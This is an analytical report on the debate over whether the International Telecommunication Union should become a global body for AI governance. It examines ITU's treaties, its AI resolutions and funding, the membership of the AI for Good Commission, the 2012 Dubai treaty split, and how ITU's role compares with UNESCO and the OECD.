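# The Debate over ITU as a Global Body for AI Governance

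## What ITU is and what a bigger role in AI would mean

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations' specialised agency for telecommunications and digital technology. It is based in Geneva and has 194 member states. Governments created it in Paris in 1865, as the International Telegraph Union, because early telegraph systems worked only within national borders and states had to agree on how messages could cross them. ITU later took on similar problems with radio, satellites and mobile phones. Since 2017 it has also worked on artificial intelligence. It runs a summit called AI for Good, publishes technical standards, trains officials and helps organise the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of states and other participants that first met in July 2026.

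Some people want ITU to do much more about AI, and others want it to stay close to telecommunications. They can easily misunderstand each other, because "governing AI" may mean anything from hosting a conference to punishing a company. How ITU works determines which of these it could do.

### Treaties, sectors and standards

ITU rests on two treaties, its Constitution and its Convention. Its member states can amend both at the Plenipotentiary Conference, held every four years. According to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the conference also adopts ITU's strategy and financial plan, elects its senior officials and passes the resolutions that guide its work. The Internet Society is a non-profit that promotes an open internet and opposes a larger ITU role in running it. The latest conference took place in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. CircleID's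 *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal text of the decisions. They re-elected the Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*, 2026). Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs ITU (ITU, summary of the 2026 Council session, 2026).

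ITU works through three sectors. ITU-R manages shared use of the radio spectrum and satellite orbits. ITU-T writes technical standards for networks and services through ten committees called study groups. ITU-D helps developing countries with networks, regulation and training. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations belong to ITU alongside the member states. Digital Watch's profile of the agency, *International Telecommunication Union*, describes this mix as unique in the UN system.

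ITU's two main instruments differ sharply in legal force. The Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds states. A government whose operators want to use certain frequencies in orbit files a notice with ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which examines it and works towards entering it in an international register. The Regulations give the Bureau a four-month deadline and require it to process every filing, whether or not anyone ever launches the satellites. ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026), the record of a Council committee, says that the Bureau received filings for about 200,000 satellites in December 2025, and that a competing operator then declared it would file for a million. The Bureau is far behind, and the Regulations also require it to report the delay to member states.

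ITU-T standards, which ITU calls Recommendations, are voluntary. Equipment makers follow them mainly so that their products will work with those of other companies. A standard becomes legally binding only when a state writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract. ITU's AI standards are also voluntary, and AI has no equivalent of the binding Radio Regulations.

### How the AI work grew

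ITU held the first AI for Good summit in 2017 to find practical uses of AI for the UN's development goals. A public repository of AI projects followed, as did a regular inventory, starting in 2018, of UN bodies' work with AI. ITU also set up temporary focus groups to explore subjects before the standards committees take them up. ITU's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists groups on health, farming and natural disasters, the first two with the UN's health and food agencies.

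The AI for Good summit has become large. ITU (2025) counted over 11,000 participants from 169 countries in 2025, and ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives over 12,000 from 177 countries in 2026. Both totals include a second event held the same week, part of the UN's long-running World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), so neither shows attendance at AI for Good alone.

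By 2025 ITU's AI work had spread across all three sectors and the central secretariat, and Bogdan-Martin ordered a strategic review to bring it together. The review identified over 100 AI activities, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which she submitted to the Council in March 2026. Staff assessed each activity for strategic priority, risk, funding and room to grow, and considered whether to expand, continue or end it. They then sorted the activities under three headings: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy.

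A count of activities is a poor measure of their importance. The same report describes the summit itself, AI clubs for schoolchildren in five African countries, a farming advice service in Lesotho and a chatbot that answers questions about network infrastructure. Some of these are only loosely connected to governance, however it is defined.

The report's other headline number, "over 470 AI standards and related publications", includes documents still in development and publications that are not standards, so the number of finished AI Recommendations must be lower. It is still substantial, since the report attributes more than 150 AI-related Recommendations to the study group on multimedia alone. Much of the standards work concerns AI inside telecommunications, for instance in running networks or compressing images, though newer projects deal with the security of AI agents.

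### The request for CHF 1 million

The March report ended by saying that resources had to keep pace with the growth, and referred the Council to a separate funding request. That request is part of ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), a proposal for spending the 11.44 million Swiss francs (CHF) left over from 2025. The 14 April version proposed CHF 1 million for "AI initiatives", partly to "reinforce ITU's leadership in AI and innovation".

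Several Council members liked the idea, but others had questions, according to the committee's record. One asked exactly what the money would buy and how much ITU was already spending on AI, given that outside contributions were supposed to pay for such work. Another noted that AI had also received a share of the 2024 savings and asked whether this would continue. After the secretariat's first answers, a number of councillors said they still could not decide without more information and changes to the document. The Deputy Secretary-General then explained that the million would serve as working capital for AI for Good, covering gaps in the yearly sponsorship without becoming a lasting charge on the regular budget.

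A smaller group then met twice and produced a compromise, which ITU issued on 7 May. It kept the million but earmarked it for 18 consultants and short-term project staff for AI for Good in 2026 and 2027. Their tasks include publicity, finding sponsors, working with other standards bodies and advising developing countries on AI standards. The compromise dropped the phrase about leadership and a reference to an "AI Fund", which, according to the April version, ITU had established in 2025. It also instructed the Secretary-General to report to the Doha conference on AI for Good's finances and on how to sustain it. ITU (2026) lists the outcome among the Council's documents as Resolution 1439.

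ITU's expenses for 2025 came to about CHF 156 million, so the AI allocation of CHF 1 million over two years is roughly 0.3 per cent of its spending, although sponsors and donors pay for more AI work. Satellite filings were taking about 14 months to process, and the May text doubled the allocation for extra staff to work on the backlog, from CHF 0.5 million to CHF 1 million. It kept the AI allocation the same but added conditions.

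The haggling reflected a disagreement about what kind of activity AI is for ITU. When the same committee discussed the financial plan for 2028 to 2031, several councillors called a dedicated AI fund premature and wanted voluntary contributions to keep paying for AI for Good. Others replied that voluntary funding did not match ITU's ambitions and that relying on it was unsustainable and unfair to developing countries. AI for Good has grown quickly on sponsorship, but sponsorship is a weak basis for any duty that states expect ITU to carry out every year.

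### Four meanings of "governing AI"

Governing a technology can mean convening the people who make decisions about it, setting technical standards for it, making binding rules, or enforcing those rules. In radio, ITU does the first three. States revise the Radio Regulations at its conferences, its study groups do the technical work, and the resulting treaty binds governments. The Bureau also checks filings against the rules, which is about as close as ITU comes to enforcement. National authorities, not ITU, license transmitters and can order them off the air.

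ITU's clearest role in AI is convening meetings. Besides the summit, it organised a 2025 AI Governance Dialogue with 53 UN partners, which brought together ministers and other participants, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Attendance shows that people find the meetings worthwhile, but not that any government or company changed course afterwards. Expanding this role would require money and the goodwill of other UN bodies, but no new legal powers.

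ITU also sets technical standards for AI. A bigger role could mean setting more standards for AI in networks, or expanding to AI systems in general, which would be a much larger change. The Internet Society wants ITU's studies of AI to stay within its technical remit and not duplicate other bodies' work.

ITU makes no binding rules on AI. To get them, states would have to negotiate a new treaty or add AI to an existing one. Besides the Radio Regulations, ITU has the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on connecting networks across borders. States split over its revision in 2012, and before the Doha conference some wanted to reopen it while others wanted to end the review. The Internet Society opposed a new negotiation, partly because states could use it to add treaty rules on matters that the Society thinks other bodies handle better. CircleID found that ITU's closing announcement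 did not explain how the conference had resolved the dispute, and that only authorised users could read the provisional Final Acts.

ITU's announced priorities for AI were modest. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the agreed priorities as secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international standards and good practice, and help for developing countries to build skills. Member states could pursue all of these through meetings, voluntary standards and training.

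ITU has no binding rules on AI to enforce. An enforcement role would require such rules first, and then powers to inspect and penalise. It would be the largest change of the four and the furthest from the Doha priorities.

Training and advice don't fit neatly into any of the four meanings, but they make up a good part of ITU's AI work. In October 2025 ITU launched a course on AI governance, with participants from 33 countries, in which officials draft five-year national plans for governing AI. It also advises governments on AI strategies and on regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings for testing new technology. A ministry with few specialists might draw heavily on such a course. If so, ITU would have some influence on binding rules that others make, though the number of participants doesn't measure how much.

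### What ITU's officials ask for

ITU's officials describe its role in broad and sometimes grand terms. In a document for the 2026 Council, ITU called itself "the UN agency for digital technologies", ready to "mediate human-digital co-existence". On its AI overview page, it more cautiously offers a neutral platform for all stakeholders "within its mandate". At the opening in Doha, Bogdan-Martin said that ITU had a responsibility to see that members at every stage of development benefit from digital technology. She said one urgent question was how to help countries deal with technologies that move faster than their institutions can adapt, according to Wang's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *国际电联秘书长呼吁共建普惠性数字未来*.

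The word "leadership" recurs in this debate and can suggest more than is being claimed. Access Partnership, a consultancy, read the 2024 Council's strategy as a way to position ITU as a key body to lead international efforts to govern AI, in what it called a crowded space. ITU's own summary of that session was narrower and presented AI for Good as a forum for global dialogue (ITU, 2024). When the deputy head of the ITU-T bureau defended the CHF 1 million in 2026, they spoke of leadership "in AI innovation" and gave new members, a database of standards and skills programmes as examples. These are claims to a central place in convening, standards and training, and they include no request for power over AI companies.

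Tomas Lamanauskas, the Deputy Secretary-General, has been the most direct about the limits. In a podcast interview that Mukherjee wrote up for *The American Bazaar*, he compared today's differences between the EU, the United States and China over AI to the old rivalry between the GSM and CDMA mobile phone standards, which converged over time. He described ITU's part as giving countries a place to talk and learn from one another, so that smaller ones do not fall behind. Asked about enforcement, he said that this role, "most of the times, falls into national governments", and that ITU is there to help them. He also assigned policy decisions to national governments, so on his account ITU would help with the rules, but states would decide their content and usually enforce them.

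## Who decides at ITU and who has no vote

Supporters of a larger role for ITU often point to its membership. They argue that global rules need the consent of the states that will live under them. Many of ITU's 194 member states are poor countries with no seat at the OECD or the G7. A rule agreed at ITU would therefore have a better claim to apply everywhere than one that a few rich countries wrote.

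Bogdan-Martin made a similar argument in her keynote at the 2025 AI for Good summit. According to Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), she said that 85 per cent of ITU's members had no AI policy and only 32 countries had significant computing power, and she called for governance that includes all nations. A year later, ITU said that the Global Dialogue "gave every country a voice".

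The premise about consent is sound for binding rules, since a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The premise about membership can be checked by counting members. But the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a state that joins ITU consents only to its Constitution and Convention. It would have to consent separately to whatever ITU might later do about AI. How much that consent is worth depends on whom the governments speak for, how they reach decisions and whether the ones with the most AI take part.

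### What Rwanda asked for

Rwanda gave the argument some practical support at the June 2025 Council session. It asked ITU to assess how ready the least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest states) were for AI, and to help them write national policies suited to their own conditions. The great majority had no such policy. Rwanda also wanted the secretariat to report back at the next session.

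Other states were receptive, according to ITU's *Summary Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (2025). Canada's councillor named two Canadian institutions that could help, and another councillor called for an AI strategy for Africa. A third suggested building on the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness, which already covered 174 countries. Councillors disagreed about funding. Several wanted ITU to make more use of existing programmes, while others said that rising demand required proper, lasting funds. The Council invited the secretariat to continue its technical support "within existing budgets". The recorded decision left out the report that Rwanda had requested.

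A country with little AI industry could thus raise its problem with ITU's governing body and get an answer from much richer states. But Rwanda asked for advice and help with policy, not for ITU to write rules, so its request is better evidence that poor states find ITU useful than that they want to give it authority over AI.

### Who may speak, propose and vote

At ITU, the formal powers belong to states. *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026), a set of slides for delegates to the Doha conference, explains who could do what there. Member states submit proposals, vote and sign the Final Acts, and each has one vote whatever its size. Companies and other organisations that belong as Sector Members could attend for a fee of CHF 7,991.60, unless ITU exempted them, but could not vote. UN agencies and regional telecommunication bodies came as observers and could ask for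 the floor to give advice within their mandates.

ITU did not invite its academic members to the conference, or its Associates, who hold a narrower class of membership. Journalists and the general public could watch the plenary if the heads of delegation approved. Proposals and final texts are public by default, but only people with a restricted ITU login can read the documents circulated during the conference. A researcher or campaigner who wants to change a decision usually has to persuade a government first.

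### The AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026 ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose membership it did not have to limit to states. Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair the commission. Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair, and ITU provides the secretariat. The commission's *Strategic Overview* gives its purpose as finding "practical pathways" to stronger trust, responsible innovation and greater human capability. The commissioners meet once a year at the AI for Good summit and issue calls to action, but they cannot make rules.

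ITU modelled the AI commission on the Broadband Commission, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. The Broadband Commission's *Commissioners* lists Rwanda's president as co-chair of that body too, alongside the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim, with the heads of ITU and UNESCO as vice-chairs. On the AI commission, UNESCO's head is an ordinary member. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, cites the older body as an example of the limits of voluntary initiatives, because a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of its advocacy. That is a little harsh, since nobody knows how many people would be offline without it. ITU's claim that the body mobilised investment is uncertain for the same reason.

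IT Edge News listed the new commission's 44 founding members. Twenty-eight come from business (counting the mobile operators' association GSMA), eight from national governments, six from international bodies and two from non-profits. None represents a university. The members include senior figures from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, and ministers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo.

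Africa is comparatively well represented on the commission. The total in Whitehead (2026), *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, seems to include the African heads of the World Trade Organization and UNESCO, who represent their organisations, not their countries. Even without them, four of the eight national governments on the commission are African. The G7 has no African member.

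Civil society has much less say. In the week of the launch, over 45 organisations and experts wrote to Bogdan-Martin about the Commission. Their *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published and signed, asks for independent civil society and academic participation in the Commission itself, and for a regular channel through which civil society can inform its work. It also asks ITU to explain how the Commission relates to the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

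The signatories wrote in a friendly tone, thanking ITU for helping to include civil society in the Global Dialogue, and appealed to its record. For two decades ITU has helped carry forward the World Summit on the Information Society, which established multistakeholder governance of the internet, in which governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society all take part in decisions. The signatories found the Commission hard to reconcile with that history.

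Many of them, including KICTANet in Kenya, Digital Rights Nepal and the Women of Uganda Network, work in countries that ITU's universal membership is supposed to help. The governments of all three countries have a vote at ITU, but these groups evidently do not think that a government's vote is enough. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who also signed, told Stokel-Walker that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people affected by AI.

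The Commission's programme partly supports the complaint. One of its three focus areas is trust, under which the commissioners are to examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI. Nearly two-thirds of the commissioners come from business, and several help run companies that any intervention would constrain.

ITU does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. An earlier version of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page listed civil society among the groups the Commission brings together. The later version omits civil society and adds that new commissioners with a wider range of perspectives are "set to join". Neither version mentions the letter. The new wording at least describes the founding members more accurately, and ITU may still respond to the letter through future appointments.

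ITU's defenders can answer that the Commission has no power over anyone and that civil society can take part elsewhere. ITU says that civil society groups help to shape the programme of the yearly WSIS Forum. Decisions still rest with states, and at least some governments, unlike campaign groups, answer to voters. These points reasonably answer the claim that companies now govern AI through the Commission, but they do little to address the signatories' objection that ITU could choose whom to invite and mostly chose companies.

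### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's keynote

A year earlier, the AI for Good summit had prompted a sharper argument about whom ITU listens to. Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin, was due to give a keynote on 8 July 2025 about the use of "social good" to promote technology. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she submitted an abstract more than a month before the talk and her slides a week before. About two hours before she was due to speak, the organisers told her to change the talk substantially or hold an informal conversation on stage instead.

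Birhane and the organisers went through her slides together. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes" and cut a slide linking Meta to illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", with the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that the organisers wanted her to drop the image or add hundreds of other logos so that it would not single out those companies. They told her she could not speak otherwise, then relented shortly before her talk.

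Both accounts are Birhane's own, and neither includes ITU's version. They agree on the main events, and she published the slides from before and after the edits, so the evidence of what changed is good, but there is much less evidence of why. Birhane concluded that ITU was protecting big technology companies, which fits the dispute over logos. The cuts about Gaza and Israel could equally reflect a UN agency's reluctance to criticise a member state. Both motives are plausible because AI for Good depends on sponsors and ITU depends on governments.

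Some criticism still reached the stage. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarises the talk as she gave it, including her argument that automated welfare systems consistently harm marginalised people. Her tally of main-stage speakers may be more telling than the row over her slides. Of the 82, 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society.

### Consensus and the Dubai conference of 2012

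States at ITU try to decide by consensus, adopting a text without a vote once nobody maintains an objection. Consensus gives small states some protection because a majority cannot simply override them. It also lets a few states block a decision or weaken it until little remains. Both happened at the World Conference on International Telecommunications in Dubai in December 2012.

Delegates from 151 states met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, which states had last debated in 1988. Hamadoun Touré, then ITU's Secretary-General, had promised there would be no votes, saying that "voting means winners and losers," according to HumanIPO.

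Some states wanted the treaty to cover the commercial terms on which operators exchange international traffic. Others thought the proposed provisions were too detailed, and one argued that they could distort the market. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* reports that delegates agreed by consensus to remove the provisions and draft a non-binding resolution instead.

Even the resolution then lost some of its substance. In ITU's *Final Transcript* (2012) of one session, Cyprus asks the chair to remove a clause about investment in internet connections. The UK agrees, nobody objects and the clause is removed. The United States objects to a line suggesting there might be no clear guidance on settling commercial disputes, and says there is a whole library of it. Burkina Faso replies that not everybody has access to those libraries. The line becomes a bland statement that people need a broader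 understanding of the subject.

Cyprus, Sweden, Japan and the UK also opposed two paragraphs inviting states to act. The paragraphs were kept but addressed only to "concerned Member States", and ITU's summary of the final text does not mention the "reasonable compensation" for carrying traffic that was in the draft. Burkina Faso had the same formal rights as the United States, but the states that wanted a weaker text had the advantage because the wording had to be something nobody would reject.

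On larger questions, consensus broke down. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 reported on IFEX's website (2012) that the chair passed a resolution about the internet in the small hours after "taking the temperature of the room". Spain's delegate protested that "had we known that it was a vote, we might well have acted differently". Iran later called a formal vote on whether the preamble should include a right of member states to access international telecommunication services. The proposal passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States, the UK, Sweden and others stated reservations immediately after the move to voting, according to the Internet Governance Project.

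DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported that 89 states signed the treaty and 55 refused. The United States, the UK, Canada and Australia were among those that refused. ITU's list of signatories includes China, Russia and Rwanda, but also Brazil, Mexico and South Korea.

Touré defended the outcome by saying that the treaty's signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection. CircleID (2012) wrote that the countries that declined to sign still dominated internet traffic. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* observed that the world now had two sets of regulations, from 1988 and 2012.

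Fiona Alexander, a former US telecommunications official, and Kevin Farmer regard the Dubai conference as a success. Writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, they credit the United States and Europe with defeating an attempt by a coalition led by Russia and China to bring the internet under ITU. They see the power to refuse to sign as a safeguard. Their description of the other side is too simple, given how many democracies signed the treaty.

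The United States and its allies already objected to the provisions on spam and network security, so they might well have rejected a treaty that satisfied the majority even without a vote. The vote clearly made the split in the membership worse, though, and someone who favours a larger ITU could blame the split on the conference's decision to abandon consensus.

Governments disagree about AI at least as much. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, told the 2026 summit that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker reports that Lamanauskas, then ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, said at the same summit that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. That left national frameworks with effects abroad, and company policies that apply to users wherever they live. Lamanauskas had little reason to understate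 what ITU could achieve. If he is right, its 194 member states can for now agree only on weaker measures, such as voluntary standards and advice, which have less need for universal consent.

### Governments that stay away

The governments of the United States and China have no representatives on the AI for Good Global Commission, although American companies fill many of its seats and the head of the Chinese equipment maker ZTE holds one. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) expressed doubt that the group would find concrete goals that transcend politics, and suggested it might be most successful in bringing AI to people without internet access.

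Both governments have stayed off the Commission but remain ITU member states with a vote. An American heads the organisation, and China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, called for openness in building a global industry when he opened a session at the 2026 summit.

The co-chairs are also counting on companies. At the launch, Kagame said that success would depend on cooperation between the public and private sectors, according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). Benioff told Axios that the members included "the people who build AI". Company heads could commit their own firms to training programmes or investment in poor countries without waiting for the US or Chinese government. But they cannot commit either government to limits on AI, and they would be reluctant to make a costly promise that their rivals had not made. Some of those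 rivals, including OpenAI and Meta, have nobody on the list of founding members.

Powerful states have a particular reason to keep their distance from ITU. "A vote of one does not win at the ITU," Alexander and Farmer warn, and they urge Washington to build coalitions. A government that finds coalition-building too slow, or loses anyway, can refuse to sign, as 55 did in Dubai. A smaller club could give the United States more control, but if it left out China, its agreements would also lack a powerful state. The United States and China are already ITU members and could start negotiating there without anyone's permission.

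## Whether AI falls to ITU, UNESCO or the OECD

Member states could open talks on AI at ITU at any time, but AI is not obviously ITU's subject, because ITU's founding treaty is about telecommunications. Two other organisations also agreed principles for AI before ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference passed its first resolution on the technology in 2022. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, did so in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, did so in 2021.

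### What ITU's Constitution covers

Article 1 of ITU's Constitution, which lists the organisation's purposes, does not mention AI. The first purpose is cooperation between states "for the improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds". Others include technical help for developing countries, more efficient telecommunication services, and spreading the benefits of new telecommunication technologies to everyone. ITU may pursue these purposes by carrying out studies, making regulations, adopting resolutions and issuing recommendations "concerning telecommunication matters".

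The annex to the ITU Constitution defines telecommunication as sending or receiving signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or similar means. "Intelligence" here has its older meaning of information. The definition therefore covers sending a question to a chatbot and receiving the answer, but not the model that produces the answer.

Someone who wanted ITU to do more would probably start from the last purpose in Article 1, which is to promote "a broader approach" to telecommunications in the global information economy and society. The wording is broad, but its subject is still telecommunications, and ITU is to pursue this purpose by cooperating with other organisations.

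Member states have broadened ITU's remit before. According to the Internet Society, ITU expanded into information and communication technologies (ICT) and did more work on the internet after the 1998 conference. Its resolutions now routinely refer to "telecommunications/ICTs", while Article 1 of its Constitution still mentions only telecommunications. Amending the Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the accredited delegations, and governments must then ratify the amendment. A resolution is much easier to pass, so the AI resolutions are the best guide to what states have authorised.

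### The AI resolutions of 2022, 2024 and 2025

ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) is the most important, because it comes from the Plenipotentiary Conference. In it, member states asked ITU to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs", including ways to make networks more efficient, and to foster the networks that people need in order to use AI. They told the Secretary-General to focus ITU's AI efforts on these tasks, and gave ITU no general authority over AI.

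One broader clause asks the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, for instance through AI for Good. The clause doesn't restrict those uses to telecommunications, so a farming advice service can fit under a telecommunications resolution. But the clause is about finding and spreading useful applications with other agencies, and it would be hard to read it as granting a power to set rules.

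Resolution 214 lists UNESCO, the OECD and a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC among those already working on AI within their own mandates. An earlier proposal in ITU's conference documents, also on AI applied to telecommunications, put UNESCO first in its list of UN bodies to cooperate with.

In *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital predicted that ITU's sectors would now probably pass their own AI resolutions. It also warned that "seemingly innocuous text" in resolutions could advance old plans for new internet standards, with serious consequences for human rights.

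The prediction came true. In ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), the standards assembly in New Delhi told ITU-T's study groups to keep applying AI to telecommunications when they write Recommendations and guidelines. The listed subjects include network management, energy use, security, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections), and "services and applications", which a study group could interpret broadly. TelecomTV's *ITU lays 'solid foundation for our digital future' at WTSA-24* (2024) reported a call at the assembly to strengthen ITU's remit over standards for ethical AI. The text that members adopted mentions trustworthiness but not ethics.

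Egypt proposed the next resolution, Resolution 91, and delegates negotiated it over 12 formal sessions at the 2025 development conference in Baku, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The resolution, reproduced in ITU's *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025), aims to help developing countries build the networks that AI needs. It also offers states help in assessing their readiness for AI, which is close to what Rwanda had asked the Council for a few months earlier. Its limit is the most explicit of all: the development sector's AI work "should remain aligned with the mandate set forth in Resolution 214", which suggests that some negotiators worried it might not.

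So the warning about innocuous text has not come true for AI, at least in these two resolutions. ITU is a little looser in practice than in its texts. Its March 2026 report to the Council lists a new standard on embodied AI (robots and other machines that AI controls) and describes GENIE.AI, an open generative AI system that governments can adapt for public services. An academic advisory body is preparing a report that will cover artificial general intelligence.

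The ITU secretariat answers that member states authorised its AI work through several ITU and UN resolutions. This is persuasive for AI for Good projects but less so for standards. A robot that depends on a network connection is arguably a telecommunications matter, but an offline robot is hard to classify that way. The UN General Assembly can ask ITU to take on work, but only ITU's members can amend its Constitution.

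### What UNESCO and the OECD do instead

In November 2021, UNESCO's then 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers AI in general. The Recommendation starts from human rights and dignity and applies them to fields such as health, education, work and the environment. It opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and says that people should not, as a general rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI.

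The Recommendation does not bind states, and a government that adopts it and then uses AI for mass surveillance faces no penalty. But UNESCO's constitution requires members to report on what they have done about its recommendations. Dozens of governments have also used UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology to examine their own laws, institutions and skills.

The OECD has only 38 members, but its AI Principles had 47 adherents after their 2024 revision, including the EU and several non-member countries. One of those countries is Egypt, which proposed Resolution 91 at ITU. The principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. They are also voluntary, but they have influenced binding law. The EU's AI Act uses a definition of an AI system very close to the OECD's.

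The OECD also works directly with the companies that build advanced AI. In February 2025 it launched a reporting framework for a code of conduct that the G7 had agreed in 2023. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test and secure their models, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign up. Participation is voluntary, and the quality of the reports depends on how candidly companies describe their own conduct. ITU has nothing comparable, and UNESCO works mainly with governments.

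| | ITU | UNESCO | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 194 states; over 1,000 companies and other bodies also belong | 194 states | 38 states; 47 adherents to the AI Principles |
| Main AI instrument | Voluntary engineering standards | 2021 Recommendation on ethics | 2019 Principles, revised in 2024 |
| Main expertise | Networks, radio, multimedia | Ethics, education, science, culture | Economic policy, comparison of national policies |
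| Follow-up | Adoption by industry, mostly for compatibility | Reports by states, readiness assessments | Tracking of national policies, voluntary company reports |

*AI Governance Beyond 2025*, a report by master's students in Geneva (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025), attributes such differences to each institution's history. They argue that organisations including ITU have added AI to old mandates without changing their structures, and that ITU's reliance on consensus slows it further. They recommend light coordination between UN bodies rather than putting one in charge. They interviewed only three people, so their wider finding that UN agencies lack AI expertise needs more support. Their point about mandates is better supported, since ITU's Constitution and resolutions confirm it.

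### Whether technical standing is enough

"Standards are taking center stage in global governance discussions," Bogdan-Martin says on ITU's *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-24)* page. The case for ITU to lead on AI rests on the importance of standards. Governments can agree that AI should be secure or fair, but the agreement has little effect until someone works out what to build and how to test it. ITU brings engineers, companies and governments together in the same committees and has long experience of turning broad aims into specifications. UNESCO's philosophers and educators are unlikely to solve problems such as how AI agents should prove their identity, which ITU's security study group is working on, according to ITU's March report.

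But even a good engineering standard does not settle whether a technology should be used. A standard for face recognition could define how to measure a system's error rate, but it would leave open whether the police should scan everyone at a demonstration. That question might matter more if the system were more accurate.

In its *Contribution to the open Consultation about the WSIS Forum 2026 event programme* (2026), the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales asked the forum to treat AI governance from a human rights perspective and to stress that governments and others must protect rights throughout the life of the AI systems they deploy. ITU helps to run the forum, so the group evidently saw some use in discussing rights there, but this does not mean it wanted ITU to decide what those rights require.

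Technical questions are also harder to separate from questions of values than either side's best examples suggest. A face recognition test that reports only average accuracy can hide frequent failures for one group of people, so choosing the measure is a technical decision that affects rights. This is a good reason to include human rights specialists in ITU's study groups, but not to let those groups settle rights questions on their own.

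Even on purely technical questions, ITU is not the only standards body. ISO and IEC write standards for AI in general through their joint committee, whereas ITU needs to find a link to telecommunications. The three bodies cooperate, and ITU reports that they have created a shared database of over 800 AI standards and technical publications. ITU has a strong claim to lead on AI in networks and on how connected systems communicate, but in other areas its engineering record only supports a claim to take part.

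### The secretariat that ITU and UNESCO share

The UN has so far avoided choosing between ITU and UNESCO. In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue and an International Scientific Panel on AI. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies form a joint secretariat for both, with support from the UN Secretary-General's office, according to ITU. The OECD, which is outside the UN system, is not part of the secretariat.

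ITU and UNESCO coordinated the work for the first Dialogue, while the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia served as co-chairs. The preparations included consultations with states and other groups, and an online portal for written submissions. ITU says it also played "an active role" in the selection process for the scientific panel, which first met online on 3 March 2026. Organizations that do such work can influence an agenda, a guest list or a first draft, but states still decide what to agree to and the panel's experts still decide what to conclude.

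ITU and UNESCO already co-chaired a working group on AI, which now covers more than 60 UN bodies. The group has produced ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, a white paper on governance and a public directory of over 800 UN projects. This is useful administrative work, and it suggests that the two agencies can divide responsibility for AI without a formal ruling.

American policy complicates the arrangement. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. It had left twice before, at the end of 1984 and at the end of 2018. It did not return the second time until 2023, so it was not a member when UNESCO adopted its ethics Recommendation. UNESCO has a broader remit on AI than ITU, but it is losing the country with many of the leading AI companies. The United States is a member of ITU, and an American heads the organization.

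The withdrawal does not expand ITU's legal authority. It might lead the United States to prefer ITU for any AI question that has to go to a UN agency, but it might equally reflect a wish to keep such questions out of the UN altogether. The American position before the Doha conference better supports the second interpretation.

### What governments and others wanted from Doha

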